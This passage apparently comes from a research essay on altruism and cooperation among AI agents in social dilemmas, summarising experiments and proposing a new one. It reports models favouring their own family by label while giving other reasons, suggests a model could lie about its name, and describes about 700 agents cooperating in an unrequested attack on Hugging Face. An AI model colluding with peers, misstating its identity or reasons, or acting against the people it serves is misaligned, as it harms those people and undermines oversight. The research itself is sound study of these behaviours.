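| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | None | Always |
| GPT 5.4 mini | None | None |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | None | None, after a peak of 70% at 80% similarity |
| GPT-4o | Mixed | Mixed, slightly higher |

The six models in the first row reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. Kundu and colleagues used another model to classify the reasons the players wrote before choosing. Self-interest was important for all six models. Appeals to "superrationality", the idea that similar reasoners will choose alike, became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases. Concern for the players' total welfare was rare, so these models cooperated much as an evidential egoist would.

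Kundu and colleagues model this with a number b, an agent's estimate of the chance that its partner would switch acts if the agent did. For two players, their formula is the one for *homo moralis*, with b in place of the degree of morality κ. Unlike κ, b is a belief about the partner and can be mistaken.

Linked choices could also help altruists escape two of the earlier traps. In Game 3 with α = 2, each player gets a utility of 6 when both cooperate. A player who switches to defecting gets 9 if the other switches too, which has probability b, and 5 otherwise. Her average is 5 + 4b, so she should switch if b is above 1/4. By a similar calculation, players in Game 2 with α = 1 should switch from mutual defection to cooperation if b is above 1/3. Two copies that reason this way would not need to be very confident that they think alike.

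Larger groups need much more confidence. Kundu and colleagues prove that agents in equilibrium fall short of the best common act by at most 1 − bⁿ⁻¹ of the range of payoffs, where n is the number of agents. With b = 0.95, that limit is 5% for two agents and 26% for seven. Cooperation was also much harder for the models in a public-goods game with more than two players. In the stag hunt, a coordination game where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, the score mattered mostly when it was low.

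The models were also easy to mislead. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when they were told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini and Claude responded to scores based on random noise. When models could read a partner's reasoning and judge the similarity themselves, they consistently rated it high.

### Regard for other models

Games played for points leave open how models treat each other at work. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, define welfare regard as a disposition to consider, for their own sake, others whom one's actions might benefit or harm. They put five models into seven working situations and counted how often each model's behaviour fitted this description. The same five models also took turns as the recipient. Four of the situations were:

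- A manager sees a reviewer insult the agent working under it, and can comfort the agent or report the reviewer.
- A coworker has filled a shared computing queue, and can give up places to an agent that is unable to run anything.
- A peer reads that another agent is struggling with a proof, and can comfort it or offer help.
- A researcher has to build an experiment that might distress another model, and can object or add safeguards, such as a way for the subject to leave.

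Claude Opus 4.8 showed regard 38% of the time on average, and the other four models 27–32%. The models differed more in the forms of regard they showed than in these averages. Claude was more generous with comfort than with practical help, and GPT-5.5 was the opposite. Grok 4.3 almost never comforted anyone but was the most willing to give up its places in the queue. Of the four forms of regard, giving up a place is the closest to the games in earlier sections, because an altruism weight measures what an agent will sacrifice. Claude was among the less generous models on this measure.

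Claude and Gemini also favoured models from their own family, while Grok treated other Groks worse. Averaged across situations, a model's rates for its own family and for others differed by up to 13 percentage points. Cassel and colleagues tested whether Claude was responding to its partner's behaviour or to its name. When agents could share resources, Claude shared 51% of the time with a GPT model labelled as Claude, but only 15% of the time with a Claude model labelled as GPT. Only the label, not the actual model, had a clear effect. Claude rarely mentioned its partner's identity when explaining these choices. It usually said that sharing was efficient, or that it refused in order to focus on its own task.

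Because the games have thresholds, favouring one's own family could change the outcomes a great deal. Suppose every model in Game 1 puts a weight of 0.8 on the welfare of its own family and 0.2 on that of others. Partners from the same family then cooperate and get 3 each, while partners from different families defect and get 1 each. A model could also gain by lying about its name.

Cassel and colleagues stress that they measured *apparent* regard. A model that comforts another may be imitating human manners or avoiding anything that looks like distress. Some of Claude's behaviour did look like concern weighed against the consequences of acting on it. When Claude monitored conversations between agents, it always stopped an abusive one if doing so left fewer than three others unchecked, but it intervened less often as the number left unchecked rose.

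Agents' concern for one another can also harm the people they work for. When an agent gives up its place in a queue, the delay falls on whoever gave it the work. Whether this is good cooperation or bad control depends on what that person would have wanted. A worse example is the recent attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which roughly 700 agents cooperated well on something nobody had asked them to do. Cassel and colleagues report that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, attributed the agents' participation to "a general inclination to help their peers". Some agents risked their own scores to test techniques for the rest. Commentators disagree about whether this was altruism, and the agents may have regarded the whole group as themselves.

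### Training agents on everyone's rewards

Some researchers train small neural networks by trial and error and write altruism directly into the reward, so they know the altruism weight exactly. A common test is Cleanup, a simulated world where agents earn rewards by picking apples. The apples grow only if some agent cleans a river, and agents can't pick apples while cleaning.

In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) trained seven agents to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards, which amounts to α = 1. Only two of these agents learned to pick apples, while the rest cleaned the river or did nothing, and the group's harvest levelled off near 40 apples. Seven other agents, trained to maximise the sum of the *logarithms* of everyone's expected rewards, reached about 120.

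The first group scored a third as much as the second on the measure it was trained to maximise. Xu and colleagues suggest that each agent was rewarded for what the others did, regardless of what it did itself, and so had trouble learning which of its own actions helped. A conflict of aims can't explain the gap, because all seven agents had the same aim.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, had found a similar pattern with two agents. They ran ten trials of a harder version of Cleanup for each kind of reward:

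| What each agent maximised | Trials in which both cleaned | Group reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reward | 0 | 0.12 |
| The sum of rewards | 0 | 0.18 |
| Its own reward, less a penalty for inequality | 2 | 0.14 |
| A combination of altruism and fairness | 9 | 0.31 |

Agents trained on the sum did better than egoists but always ended up with one cleaner and one free rider. Wei and colleagues chose the weights for their own method after a preliminary search, which may overstate its performance. In a second game, where agents can ruin an orchard by overpicking, the first two rows and the last ranked in the same order, but this comparison used a single random seed.

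Neither experiment checked whether one agent could have raised the total by changing its behaviour alone. If it could, the agents had not finished learning. Otherwise they were stuck, like the full altruists who both defect in Game 2. Xu and colleagues also found that, under the logarithmic objective, agents with α = 0.7 picked the most apples and those with α = 1 the fewest. This might mean only that an agent learns faster when its reward depends more on its own acts. Xu and colleagues admit that their more successful algorithm departs from their theory, and that newer algorithms might help the agents trained on the sum.

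The logarithms also change which problems an altruist faces. They require positive payoffs, so suppose we add 1 to every payoff in Game 1. An agent that maximises log(own payoff) + α × log(other's payoff) will cooperate with a cooperator if α is at least 0.29 and with a defector if α is at least 0.63. With α = 1/2, it prefers to match its partner's choice, whereas an ordinary altruist with the same weight prefers to do the opposite. Xu and colleagues derive the first threshold, above which mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Between the two thresholds, mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so a fairer reward can introduce the coordination problem of Game 2 into Game 1.

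### Simulating a bargain

Instead of giving systems the right weights, developers could train them to work out what the people affected would agree to. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose this as a version of virtual bargaining for machines. Since simulating a negotiation is expensive, a system would do so only when the stakes are high or the case is unusual, and would otherwise follow a rule. In their formula, it picks the method with the highest expected value of

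(product of everyone's gains from the arrangement) − (cost of the method).

Nash's bargaining solution maximises the same product and doesn't depend on the scale of people's utilities, but subtracting a cost from the product makes the scale matter. If simulating a bargain raises the product from 4 to 6 at a cost of 3, it isn't worth doing. If we double the numbers that represent Ann's gains, the product rises from 8 to 12 and the simulation becomes worthwhile, although nobody's preferences have changed.

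Levine and colleagues tested four models on 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open an absent collaborator's protected file without permission. In half the cases, breaking the rule would benefit everyone involved. The researchers prompted the models to give a simple judgement, follow rules, simulate a bargain, or choose between rules and bargaining. All four approaches were nearly perfect on the easy cases. On the hard ones, rule-following did badly, while bargaining was nearly perfect but produced the longest answers. Models that chose their own method fell between the two in accuracy and length.

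The researchers decided which answers were correct, using the bargain as their standard in the hard cases. The bargaining prompt therefore told the models how their answers would be marked. The results show that models can apply this standard when asked, which is useful, but they don't show that the standard is right.

Each model also judged its cases alone, so the test does not show whether two systems would settle on the same bargain. They might use different bargaining solutions, as Ann and Ben could, or estimate people's gains differently.

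### Varying concern and messages

The language-model experiments did not vary how much the models had learned to care about others, and the Cleanup experiments varied it only in small networks that cannot talk. None of these experiments switched free messages on and off. A direct test would train versions of one language model on choices about how to divide benefits between two people, with the weight α set to 0, 1/2, 1 or 2. The experimenters would then check the weight each version had learned by giving it new divisions to choose between, with a recipient who makes no choice. This is much like the method He and colleagues used to measure people's altruism.

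The trained versions would play the three games once, for payoffs that go to the people they serve, without any instruction to be selfish. In half of the trials, they could exchange messages first. If each version maximises separately and treats its partner's choice as independent, the average payoff per player should be roughly as follows:

| | Without messages | With messages | If both follow the best joint plan |
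|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, α = 1/2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Game 2, α = 1 | 3 or 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Game 3, α = 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Game 2 would test whether talking removes pessimistic beliefs. Games 1 and 3 would test whether models follow a joint plan when each would rather depart from it. The versions with α = 0 would provide the egoist baseline.

Each version should play against copies of itself and against other models trained to the same weight. The experimenters should sometimes reveal the partner's identity, sometimes hide it and sometimes misstate it. If only known copies reach the last column, linked choices are a better explanation than team reasoning. The experimenters should also ask each model how likely its partner is to cooperate. Ten samples per decision would be too few and several hundred would be better, because a model that cooperates 25% of the time will defect ten times in a row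 about one time in eighteen, and 25% is the point at which a full altruist in Game 2 should change her choice.

Game 3 matters most for developers who want to make their systems kinder. If two systems with α = 2 still cooperate in that game after talking, while two with α = 1 defect, the extra kindness will have reduced the payoff of each person they serve by a third.
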